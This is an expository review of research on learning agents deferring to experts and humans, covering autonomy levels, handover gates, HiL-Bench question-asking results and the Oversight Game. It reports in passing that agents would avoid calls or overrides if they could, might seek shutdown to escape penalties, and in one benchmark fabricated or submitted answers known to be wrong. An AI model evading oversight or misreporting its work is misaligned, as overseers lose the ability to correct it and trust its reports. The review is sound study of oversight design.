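A learner that always defers can end up with a poor estimate of its own ability. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared five methods that let a learner ask an expert for an action in any state. The experts were automatic controllers of the kind industry uses to hold a temperature or fluid level steady, so the results apply to human experts only by analogy. All five methods used the same underlying learner, and the researchers ran each method 50 or 100 times on each of four tasks.

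In one method, IBRL, the learner's critic estimates the Q-values of the expert's action and the learner's own action, and the action with the higher estimate is executed. Wherever the expert's action scores higher, the learner records only what happened after that action. The critic's estimate for the learner's own action goes stale, but the learner keeps adjusting its policy to that estimate. Berthelot and colleagues call this a *critic blind spot*.

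The blind spot should do the most harm when the expert is nearly perfect, because the learner then defers almost everywhere. In a task of controlling the liquid levels in four tanks, the expert reached 98% of the return that a learner without an expert achieved. IBRL scored 239.4 and the learner without an expert scored 243.1, a difference of about 1.5% that is small but statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.031). The effect didn't appear in a glass furnace task, where the expert reached 80%. A further test suggests that most of the shortfall came instead from IBRL's use of the expert's action when it estimates future rewards.

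A weak expert caused a different problem for Residual SAC, a method in which the learner adds a correction of limited size to the expert's action. When a simulated aircraft had to fly in a circle, the expert's errors were too large for the correction to undo, and the method scored 3,211 while the other four scored above 9,200. Better estimates of the expert's competence would not have helped, because the limit prevented the learner from acting on them. In the tank task, the same limit was an advantage. The learner started at the expert's level and finished with the best score, 250.4.

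A third method lets the expert act for the first part of training and the learner for the rest. It scored highest on the aircraft task when the expert was properly tuned. When the researchers mistuned the expert, this method's score fell to −6,590. Their own method, EDGE, which could still call on the expert later, scored −4,745 under the same conditions.

EDGE chooses between expert and learner at random, with odds that depend on the scores:

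probability of using the expert = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ)),

where d is the expert's score minus the learner's and τ sets how random the choice is. If the expert is ahead by 2τ, EDGE uses the expert 88% of the time and the learner's own action 12% of the time, so neither estimate goes stale. The scores themselves are deliberately pessimistic. EDGE keeps several estimates of each Q-value, takes the lowest and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among them. This looks like the reverse of optimism, but here the random choice already takes care of exploration, which leaves the scores free to guard against flattering errors.

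EDGE scored 242.7 on the tanks, level with the learner that had no expert. It did not have the best score on any of the four tasks, and no method was best on all four. Berthelot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method based on the expert's quality, whether a failure ends the episode, and the kind of disturbance expected.

### Learning a level of autonomy from approvals and overrides

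A controller can be consulted thousands of times for nothing, whereas a person's time is expensive and a random handover in traffic may be dangerous. On the other hand, people can tell the agent that it was about to make a mistake. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, use such reactions to learn how much autonomy an agent should have in each situation. Their running example has four levels:

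- no autonomy, where the human performs the action
- verified autonomy, where the agent needs approval before it acts
- supervised autonomy, where the agent acts while a human watches and can override it
- unsupervised autonomy, where no human is involved

In each state, the agent picks an action and a level. Its objective adds the cost of the task, the cost of operating at that level and the cost to the human. It starts without knowing how the human will react, and learns from experience how often the human approves, refuses or overrides each action. It also learns where the human tends to take the system after an override, so its plans account for what happens after it loses control.

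The best level of autonomy depends on how often the human objects. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 2 for each request for approval, 1 for each supervised action and another 8 for each override. In the model, a refusal leaves the agent in the same state, so it has to ask again. If the human accepts 90% of its actions, the expected penalty per completed action is 2/0.9 ≈ 2.2 under verified autonomy and 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8 under supervised autonomy, so the agent should move up to supervised autonomy. If the human accepts only 70%, the penalties are about 2.9 under verified autonomy and 3.4 under supervised autonomy, so the agent should keep asking for approval.

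The exploration problem comes back here, because an agent that has only ever asked for approval has no record of how often a supervisor would override it. In Basich and colleagues' *gated exploration*, the agent tries neighbouring levels, more often when their expected cost is low, but it needs a human's permission before it enters a level that it isn't yet allowed to use. The designer decides which levels to allow at the start. Basich and colleagues advise a tight limit where failure would be serious and a looser one elsewhere. If the limit is too tight and never loosened, the agent may be unable to learn the best policy.

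An agent penalized for overrides has a reason to prefer unsupervised autonomy, where nobody is watching to override it. The list of allowed autonomy levels also prevents the agent from moving to that level without permission.

The agent learns how much autonomy the human will tolerate, which may differ from the gap in competence between them. Basich and colleagues informally describe an agent's true competence as the highest level of autonomy it can handle without human overrides. If a distracted supervisor leaves mistakes uncorrected, they look the same to the agent as good decisions. A nervous supervisor will keep the agent at a lower level than its competence warrants.

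### Rating the handover afterwards

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan try to get better judgements from people by asking at a better time. Someone who has to decide in an instant whether to take control may be tired, careless or delayed by a slow connection. In their design, AGSA, a separate program called the gate calls the human, who then rates the call.

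The gate shouldn't call the human based on the agent's uncertainty alone. In a driving example, an uncertainty measure gave a low alarm when the car was pointing the wrong way. An agent can become familiar with a dangerous place after a few visits, so its uncertainty falls although the danger remains. A gate that imitated past human takeovers made the opposite mistake and raised an alarm at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

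When AGSA's gate calls, the human says whether the situation called for help, drives for a fixed number of steps, and then says whether this stretch went better than the one they drove before. A reward model learns from those comparisons to score states and actions. The gate's reward is

rating of the call + λ × (sum of the learned scores),

with the sum running over the stretch that the human drove. It calls the human whenever it expects more total reward from calling than from leaving the agent in control. The gate is therefore credited for what happens after a handover.

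The agent has a very different reward, which is −1 for the action just before a call and 0 for its other actions. While the human drives, the agent receives no reward and its training record pauses. If the agent controlled the gate, its best policy would be never to call. Because the gate decides, the agent can avoid the −1 only by staying out of situations in which the gate would call, which are mostly situations it should avoid. However, a dangerous manoeuvre that the gate misclassifies as safe gets the same reward as a safe one, and a crash that the gate failed to predict carries no penalty.

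Xue and colleagues first tested AGSA on three simulated walking and running robots, using trained programs of low, medium and high skill in place of people. The agent did well even with unskilled helpers. But the program that stood in for human judgement computed its ratings from the simulator's rewards and values, so these tests couldn't show whether people give good ratings.

The driving test used real people. They were students who hardly knew the simulator, and the experiment added random delays and speed changes to make their control worse. The trained agent then drove new routes alone.

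| Method | Steps needing human attention, of 20,000 | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 7,900 | 40% |
| RLIF, human decides when to take over | 20,000 | 19% |
| PVP, human decides when to take over | 20,000 | 17% |
| Gate that calls when uncertain | 17,300 | 0% |

AGSA needed the least attention and had the fewest safety violations during training. In the final test, however, its agent had 5.8 violations per route, compared with 3.9 for RLIF's, perhaps partly because it drove further. A 40% success rate is far from safe driving, and each method had only three runs. The result still supports the idea that inexperienced people can judge a handover better than they can time one.

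AGSA leaves one part of the exploration problem open. The human rates only the calls that the gate makes, so if the gate wrongly treats a situation as safe and doesn't call, it gets no feedback showing that it should have.

### The chance that the human takes over

Banik and Hovakimyan's switching rule includes the probability, p, that the human would step in unprompted, which neither of the previous designs considers. Their model also separates two costs that the examples so far have combined: h, the human's cost of trying to take over, and a, the agent's cost of requesting a handover.

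Let g be the competence gap. Compared with leaving the agent in control, the team gains

pg − h if the human tries to take over alone, and

g − h − a if the agent requests a handover and the human accepts.

As before, a lone attempt is worth making when g is above h/p. It is also better than a joint handover as long as g is below a/(1 − p). Above that level, the risk that the attempt fails costs more than the agent's request. Lone takeovers can be the best choice only if the lower limit is below the upper one, which requires

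p > h/(h + a).

With h = 5 and a = 3, p has to be above 0.625.

| Chance p that a takeover succeeds | Human takes over alone | Agent requests a handover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | gap above 8 |
| 0.8 | gap from 6.25 to 15 | gap above 15 |
| 0.95 | gap from about 5.3 to 60 | gap above 60 |

When the human is attentive, a smaller advantage is enough to justify a takeover because fewer attempts fail. Each attempt carries a penalty of 5 whether or not it works, so the average penalty per successful takeover is 10 when half of the attempts fail, but only about 5.3 when 95% succeed. The agent's request also becomes less useful, since it adds a penalty of 3 to guarantee a takeover that would almost certainly have happened anyway.

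The theorem as printed gives a different answer for the top row. It would leave the agent in control up to a gap of h/p = 10, but under the model's costs a joint handover gives a net gain at any gap above h + a = 8. Anyone using the rule with an inattentive human should compare the gains directly.

*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) varied p in a simple simulated system where its critical value was 0.636. Lone takeovers were never the best choice below that value, first appeared at about 0.68, and were best in 32 of 40 steps when p was 0.9. In a simulated lane-keeping task, switching cut a measure of worst-case cost from 270 for the agent alone to 220. The human alone scored 223, so nearly all of the reduction came from having the better driver.

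An earlier version, which Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, describe, also covers a human and an agent whose aims partly differ.

The meaning of p also varies between the papers. In *Flip-Team* it is the chance that an attempted takeover works, which depends on factors such as delays in the controls. The quadrotor paper calls it the human's propensity to intervene. The formula fits the *Flip-Team* meaning better, because it applies the penalty h to every attempt, and someone who isn't paying attention makes no attempt and should incur no penalty.

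This matters once the system has to estimate p. For the quadrotor, Banik and Hovakimyan propose a running average that rises after each step with an override and falls after each step without one. If the average starts at 0.8 and keeps 90% of its previous value at each step, ten steps without an override bring it down to 0.28. With the costs above, the system would then stop relying on the human and might sound an alert. But the pilot may have been watching closely and seen nothing to correct. A fairer estimate would count only the steps at which the human should have taken over, but identifying those steps requires already knowing the competence gap.

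## Rewarding an agent for asking for help at the right time

A learned switch or gate, separate from the agent, determines when to call the human. An agent can also make that decision itself by asking a question. The human answers the question and the agent continues the task, so the handover lasts only as long as the answer.

Much of the recent work on this concerns *language-model agents*, programs that use a text-trained model to write code, run commands and operate other software. These agents tend to guess when a request leaves something out. HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) tests whether they notice that a task lacks information only a human has.

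### Tasks with holes in them

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) builds on 300 tasks that strong models could already solve. Half are software-engineering tasks, and half ask for an SQL database query. Experts added three to five *blockers* to each task. A blocker is a gap that stops the agent from finishing correctly and that it can't fill by searching or by a lucky guess. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, such as a query about "quick pit stops" that never defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East". The other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

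The researchers kept a task only if models without help solved it at most 5% of the time and at least one model came close to 90% when it had all the answers. An agent that can ask for help and still fails has therefore mostly failed at asking. Most blockers show up only once the work has begun, so reading the instructions carefully isn't enough to find them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the SQL blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

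The agent asks for help by sending a question to a tool named ask_human. A second language model, not a human, compares the question with the task's list of blockers. It returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them, and the words "irrelevant question" if not. Vague questions count as irrelevant and each question can get the answer for only one blocker, so an agent learns nothing by asking what else it should know.

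### Over-asking and under-asking

The benchmark's main score, *Ask-F1*, combines two fractions:

precision = questions that target a blocker / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers. If an agent resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it instead asks one question that resolves one blocker, its recall is 20%, its precision is 100% and its Ask-F1 is 33%.

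These are the SQL results before any special training. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 6.6 |
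| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 4.5 |

GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per task, although the average SQL task has four blockers. Gemini asked more than six, wasted about two thirds of them, and still missed 41% of the blockers. On the software tasks, the same four models solved 67% to 85% when given all the information and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for it. GPT-5.5, which the researchers also tested, did much better on the software tasks when it had to ask, solving 32%, but it solved only 27% of the SQL tasks.

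An agent that notices a gap doesn't always ask about it. In 20 of its failed SQL attempts with the tool available, Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of those, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

Ask-F1 can rank agents differently than their task success rates would. An agent that finds three of four blockers without a wasted question scores 86% but fails the task, because it must resolve every blocker. An agent that asks 12 questions to find all four scores 50% but can succeed. On Scale AI's public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve about 20% of all tasks, but their Ask-F1 scores are 30% and 43%.

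Instructions alone can change how much an agent asks. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told the coding agent Codex that it must ask questions and would fail otherwise. Its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 7% to 53%. With similar wording, Claude Code solved only 12%. A standing instruction to ask is also better suited to a benchmark where every task has several blockers than to ordinary work, where many requests need no clarification.

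### What a question earns

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an openly available model, to ask better questions. The agent gets 0.3 for each question that targets a new blocker and loses 0.1 for each one that is irrelevant or repeats a blocker it has already resolved. At the end of the task it also gets a coverage reward, the share of the blockers it found:

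total reward = 0.3 × hits − 0.1 × misses + (blockers found / blockers in the task)

Let p be the chance that the next question hits. The per-question part is then worth

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1,

which is positive when p is above 0.25. For any reward h for a hit and penalty m for a miss, the break-even point is m/(h + m).

The coverage reward lowers that threshold. In a task with four blockers, each one found adds another 0.25, so a hit is worth 0.55 and the break-even hit rate falls to 0.1/0.65, or about 0.15. This can decide whether an agent learns to ask at all. In the benchmark, Grok 4.20's questions hit 19% of the time. An agent learning with that hit rate would lose about 0.02 per question under the per-question reward alone and gradually stop asking, but would gain about 0.02 per question with the coverage reward added.

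The penalty for a miss has a large effect. The values below assume four blockers, a reward of 0.3 for a hit and the coverage reward.

| Penalty for a miss | Break-even chance of a hit | Value of a question that hits half the time | Value of a question that hits one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.225 | −0.035 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.125 | −0.215 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.175 | −0.755 |

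With no penalty, even a random question has positive value, so the agent does best by asking until it runs out of steps. With a penalty of 0.9, an agent does best by never asking if its questions are useful half the time, which is about the precision Claude and the GPT models had on SQL.

The design also has a gate that gives the agent the coverage reward only if it has found at least one blocker. Trinh and colleagues say this prevents policies that avoid asking. As printed, though, the gate changes nothing, because an agent that has found no blockers has a coverage of 0/4 = 0 anyway. An agent that never asks earns 0, and its incentive to ask is the 2.2 it could earn by finding all four blockers without a miss. A gate would matter if the agent could earn something without asking, such as a bonus for having asked no irrelevant questions.

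This reward avoids the worst fault of a flat bonus for handovers, which is that the agent can create unnecessary handovers to collect it. Experts set the blockers in advance, and the agent loses reward for repeating a question. But this requires a complete list of the missing information, which exists only because the researchers created the gaps themselves. On an ordinary job, someone would have to judge each question.

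The reward doesn't depend on solving the task, so an agent that finds all four blockers and ignores the answers earns the same 2.2 as one that uses them. Rewarding only success would fix this, but the agent would find it hard to learn from that reward. An agent that finds each of four blockers 61% of the time, independently, finds all four in only 14% of attempts. In the other 86%, it would earn nothing for its good questions.

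### What the training achieved

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. In *HiL-Bench*, a summary of the work, they report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on SQL and 17 on software. The share of tasks solved also rose, even though the reward didn't include it. Each copy also asked better questions on the kind of task it wasn't trained on, though these gains were smaller.

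Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer counts against the idea that it memorised tricks for databases. But both kinds of task use the same tool and judge and have three to five blockers, so part of what transferred may be the habit of asking roughly four questions per task. The improvement in precision suggests that the model learned more than this habit, and a test on tasks with no missing information would help to show whether it did. Each domain also has only 30 test tasks, so a single task changes the share solved by more than three percentage points.

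Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained on a mixture of ambiguous and clear questions, so their agent also had to learn when to keep quiet. It gets 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for asking about a clear one. It also loses 0.3 for staying silent on an ambiguous question, while silence on a clear one earns 0. If q is the chance that a question is ambiguous, this part of the reward favours asking when

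0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) > −0.3q,

that is, when q is above 1/3. Without the penalty for silence, the threshold would be 1/2.

The agent also earns a reward for what the human's reply contributes:

0.3 × [log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)].

A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer before and after the human's reply. The agent earns about 0.42 for a reply that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and about 0.04 for one that raises it from 0.8 to 0.9. The agent therefore gets credit for the human's work in proportion to how much it helped.

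In a dataset of questions about financial tables, the trained agent asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. An untrained model instructed to choose for itself whether to ask did so on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions are ambiguous, so about six in ten of the trained agent's requests were still unnecessary.

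### Yielding to an expert the agent has never met

The agents in these experiments could practise with their helper, but *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) removes that opportunity. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), an agent called the novice masters an easy version of a task and then faces a harder version with an expert available. At every step, a coordination policy decides which of them acts, and it can take control back from the expert. The policy has to learn when to yield before it has interacted with the expert or seen the harder version.

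The coordination policy has joint credit, minus a charge for every step the expert takes:

reward on an expert step = R(s, a) − αR̄

Here R̄ is the average reward per step that the expert earns alone, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the penalty for using the expert. If the expert averages 2 per step and α is 0.4, each expert step has a penalty of 0.8. At α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert earns about zero. The researchers test several values of α and combine the results into one score.

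The benchmark covers 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. All the experts are programs. The harder version of an environment might have an 8 × 8 grid instead of a 5 × 5 one, or objects with new shapes and colours.

The researchers choose a strategy without the expert by testing candidates on the easy tasks, with a deliberately under-trained agent in the novice's role and the real novice in the expert's. For the robot arm, the novice had learned from 100 demonstrations and the under-trained agent from 10. A typical strategy is to yield control whenever the novice's confidence falls below some threshold, and the tests show which threshold scores best.

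The rehearsal worked well in most environments, where choosing the strategy under the real test conditions would have improved the result very little. But the researchers left out environments where they couldn't make a suitable weakened novice, and they note that the method did poorly in many of those.

The strategies themselves were the weak point. None of the 23 methods was the best in more than three of the 19 environments. In several environments, calling the expert at random, at a rate tuned in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods. To estimate the best possible result, Danesh and colleagues trained a coordination policy with full access to the expert and the harder tasks. The ordinary methods came close to that result in two grid puzzles and a climbing game. They fell far behind on the robot-arm tasks, where the trained policy scored about 14% higher than the best ordinary method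 on one task and between 21% and 40% higher on the other four.

Part of the problem seems to be that the novice's confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask for help. In 15 of the 19 environments, privileged policies did better when given the scene itself than when given only the novice's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop a usable signal of when it needs help.

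*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves a bound relating an agent's excess cost to the error in its estimate of its own success. It concludes that improving this estimate matters more than improving the rule that uses it to decide when to ask.

### Small concessions and ideal helpers

An agent that asks what "quick" means gives up very little, because it still finishes the task and collects any reward. HiL-Bench has no action for handing the whole task to the human, so a high Ask-F1 doesn't show that an agent would do so when the human is better at it. YRC-Bench comes closer because the expert takes control, but the coordination policy can take it back at the next step. Neither benchmark tests a handover after which the agent can no longer earn reward.

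The helpers also answer at once, and their answers don't get worse as the questions add up. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that simulated experts may lack the variability and biases of people, and that real costs change with time and context. People also differ in how patient they are. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) gives its simulated users different preferences. One penalises a question by 0.1 if the agent hasn't first tried to solve the problem, and another by 0.5 if the question isn't in Italian.

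People also give wrong answers. In a model from *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, asking carries a fixed penalty κ and the answer is wrong with probability ε. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, an agent that always asks and follows the answer has an expected loss of κ + ε, so asking is worthwhile only if the agent's own chance of a mistake is higher than κ + ε. Suppose the agent would be wrong 30% of the time and κ is 0.10. It should ask a helper who errs 15% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.25, but not a tired one who errs 25% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.35. The HiL-Bench reward does not account for ε, since a well-aimed question earns 0.3 however reliable the answer is.

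Agents succeed less often when the answers they get are incomplete. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random sentences of a simulated customer's replies from the agent, and the customer didn't know what the agent had missed. In a set of booking tasks, hiding about 40% of the sentences cut one trained agent's success from 85.5% to 74.6%. Warning agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after an incomplete reply, but success rose only 1.9 points for an untrained agent and fell 1.2 points for a trained one. The agent couldn't tell which details it lacked, and it flagged as missing about half of those it had already received.

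## A shared reward for an agent that defers and a human who oversees

The helpers in the last set of experiments answered whenever the agent asked. A real supervisor may not be paying attention, and then asking achieves nothing. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this situation as a game between two players who receive the same reward. The agent decides whether to defer, and the human decides whether to check.

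### Two choices at every step

The game starts with a program that already does the task. Its policy stays fixed, and at each step it proposes an action. The agent is a learning layer on top of this program that chooses either to *play*, which carries out the proposed action, or to *ask*, which defers to the human. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action, let it stand or shut the system down. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead.

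The human therefore can't overrule an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study situations where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, and safety depends on the agent choosing to defer. They have the agent and the human choose at the same time because nobody can monitor every decision in real time.

Both players receive

reward = −λ (if the executed action is unsafe) − c_ask (if the agent asks) − c_over (if the human oversees).

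The gridworld experiment described below sets λ to 50 and the other two penalties to 0.1 each. To use this reward, a designer has to list the unsafe actions in each state and set a penalty for using the human's attention. The designer doesn't need the reward the original program learned from, which may be unavailable.

This formula gives joint credit for safety but none for finishing the task. Its terms are all zero or negative, so the best possible total is 0, which is also what a system earns after shutdown. If oversight can end in shutdown, an agent that expects 3 points of future penalties could avoid them by asking once and getting itself stopped, for a penalty of 0.2. The experiments avoid this problem because oversight never shuts the system down in the gridworld, and in the tool-use tasks finishing earns 30 points while halting earns at most 9.

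### What a potential game guarantees

In a *potential game*, every pair of policies, one for the agent and one for the human, has a single number called the *potential*. When either player changes policy alone, that player's value changes by exactly as much as the potential does. In reward shaping, the potential was a number for each state. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extended potential games from single decisions to games that move through many states.

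In such a game, each player's value is the potential Φ plus a remainder that the player can't influence:

value to the agent = Φ + A(the human's policy)

value to the human = Φ + H(the agent's policy)

Overman and Bayati's first theorem is that if an agent's switch from asking to playing in one state doesn't lower the agent's value, it doesn't lower the human's value either. The theorem requires a potential game and the *ask-burden assumption*, which is that H doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking, so the human gets no benefit from being asked apart from the potential.

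In the proof, the human's policy stays the same, so A does too, and any gain to the agent is a gain in Φ. By assumption H doesn't fall, so the human's value, Φ + H, can't fall either. If the agent gains 4, the human gains at least 4. But if H fell by 6 because the human liked being consulted, the same switch would leave the human 2 points worse off.

A shared reward always meets both conditions, because Φ is then the common value and both remainders are zero. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes the theorem trivial, since two players with the same value always gain and lose together.

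The theorem could be more informative when the players' rewards differ. Overman and Bayati offer an example in which oversight always shuts the system down, requests lower only the human's reward, and the outcome of an action is always worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. That last condition rules out an action worth 10 to the agent and −10 to the human, which is the kind of action a supervisor should worry about. The example also covers fewer cases than these conditions suggest. A potential exists only if the players' gains and losses cancel when they change their choices in turn and return to where they started. In a one-step version of the example, they cancel only if the outcome is worth exactly the same to both.

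Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for players with slightly different rewards. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the agent can lower the human's return by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 200, four times the penalty for an unsafe action, so the guarantee is weak unless the differences are tiny.

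### Safe policies and what they cost

The second theorem applies to the shared reward. It assumes that at least one pair of policies never executes an unsafe action from the starting state. The safe pair with the lowest expected charges for asking and overseeing is then stable in a limited sense, because neither player can reduce the charges by changing policy alone without making the pair unsafe. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a safe change that reduced the charges would produce a safe pair with charges below the minimum. Such a pair therefore exists, but the players still have to find it.

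The theorem treats safety as a fixed requirement, whereas the reward only penalises violations. Overman and Bayati therefore work out a penalty large enough to make the best pair of policies safe:

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

Here every unsafe pair must have at least a chance η of causing a violation. With charges of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 50 is enough only if η is above 0.4. This condition is demanding because an agent that usually asks next to a hazard but plays there one time in a thousand is unsafe, yet its chance of a violation may be far below 40%. If policies can include random choices, that chance can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no positive η satisfies the condition. The proof also applies the full penalty to every violation, although discounting reduces the penalty for later ones.

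A third theorem limits how much of the task's value is lost through corrections. If each correction loses at most ε compared with letting the original program act, with that program carrying on afterwards, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 10, which equals the whole reward for reaching the goal in the gridworld. The limit on each correction's loss can fail to hold if the human shuts down a system that would otherwise have done well.

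### One step with the gridworld's charges

Consider a single step in which the proposed action does harm with probability p, and suppose oversight removes the danger completely. The expected reward for both players is:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | −50p | −50p − 0.1 |
| **Agent asks** | −50p − 0.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing together is better than playing and trusting when 50p > 0.2, where p is the chance of harm, so the threshold is p = 0.004. At a 1% chance of harm, asking and overseeing lowers the reward by 0.2 but avoids an expected loss of 0.5. If oversight removed the danger only half the time, the threshold would double to 0.008.

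When harm is certain, the shared reward is −50 if the agent plays and the human trusts, and −0.2 if the agent asks and the human oversees. But if they start out playing and trusting, an agent that switches to asking alone lowers the reward to −50.1, because the human still trusts. A human who switches to overseeing alone also lowers it to −50.1, because the agent still plays. Neither gains by changing alone, so this pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*. Asking and overseeing is also an equilibrium, with a reward 49.8 points higher.

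A larger penalty doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If λ is 5,000, both players receive −5,000 when the agent plays and the human trusts, and −5,000.1 if either player alone switches. The first theorem doesn't rule out this equilibrium either. When the human trusts, an agent that switches from asking to playing saves both players 0.1, as the theorem guarantees, but the harm still happens. The theorem takes the human's policy as given, so it doesn't cover what would have happened if the human had been ready to respond.

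The players can also get stuck with too much oversight. If p is 0.003, they earn −0.2 when the agent asks and the human oversees, but would earn −0.15 if the agent played and the human trusted it. If only one of them switches, the reward falls to −0.25, so neither does.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

Leonardos and colleagues prove that learners in a potential game reach an approximate equilibrium when each improves its own policy in small steps using policy gradient, a standard method that doesn't require them to communicate. They also point out that a game can have several equilibria with different values. In the one-step game with certain harm, ending up with either −0.2 or −50 is consistent with their theorem.

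The outcome depends on where the players start. If the human oversees with probability h, asking instead of playing changes the expected reward by

50ph − 0.1.

The agent therefore learns to ask when h is above 0.002/p. If harm is certain, the human has to oversee more than one step in 500. If the chance of harm is 1%, the human has to oversee more than 20% of steps. Since the two charges are equal, overseeing raises the shared reward only when the agent asks at a rate above the same threshold. If both players start above it, each gives the other more reason to keep asking or overseeing, but if both start below it, the agent drifts towards playing without asking and the human towards trusting it. With these charges, this failure is unlikely for obvious dangers but a real possibility for rare ones.

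Game theorists study a similar problem in the *stag hunt*, where two hunters must work together to catch a stag but each can catch a hare alone. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes a similar threshold, where both players end up hunting the stag if each is confident enough that the other will. Learners often miss this better outcome. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites evidence that many recent algorithms failed to find the best equilibrium in two small games with a similar structure. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the team's return ended near 60 or near 20, depending on how risk-averse the learners were.

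A failed attempt to cooperate loses less in the Oversight Game than in a stag hunt, where a hunter who waits alone for the stag goes without a hare. An agent that asks when the human doesn't oversee loses only 0.1. If the charges are equal and joint oversight is the better choice, the threshold is also below one half, so players who start by choosing at random will move towards joint oversight.

### When the human ignores the request

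The human could avoid the bad equilibrium by waiting for a request before choosing whether to oversee or trust. If the human knew that harm was certain, overseeing after a request would earn −0.2 and trusting would earn −50.1. The agent could then expect the human to oversee, so it would ask.

But the human may not know about the danger. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to lift an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The lift is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, so she expects

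0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

If the operator doesn't treat a request as evidence of danger, she will trust the robot even when it asks. A request would then reduce the shared reward by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't make one, and the load falls. The model applies a penalty for overseeing only if the robot has asked, and that penalty is zero in this example, so it doesn't explain the failure. She would start to oversee only if she thought the chance of a problem was above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

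The failure disappears if the robot asks only when it has found a hazard and the operator knows this. A request then raises her estimate of the danger from 30% to 100%, and she stops the lift. The robot is also unsure whether this operator minds accidents enough to stop it, and puts the chance at 50%. Even so, compared with never asking, this arrangement is worth

0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

per proposal on average. If the robot asked about every lift, the requests would carry no information, and the operator would be back at an expected 49 and would trust it. A charge for asking therefore has a second use. Besides paying for the human's time, it can keep requests rare enough to mean something.

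However, a shared reward that subtracts the same penalty for every request doesn't account for their cumulative effect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that requests beyond what the reviewer can handle use up attention the reviewer will need for the next dangerous action. The hundredth request of the day may therefore do far more harm than the first.

Tong also considers how the operator might learn over many lifts if the hazard persists. She could learn from an accident, since in the example 90% of hazardous lifts end with a fallen stack or a dropped item, and neither happens when the shelf is sound. The robot could instead keep asking after she ignores its first request. If she takes that request into account from the next round on, asking every time is better than never asking as long as the chance that she minds is above 0.12/γ, or about 13% with γ = 0.9. Tong doesn't compare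 asking with waiting for her to learn from accidents.

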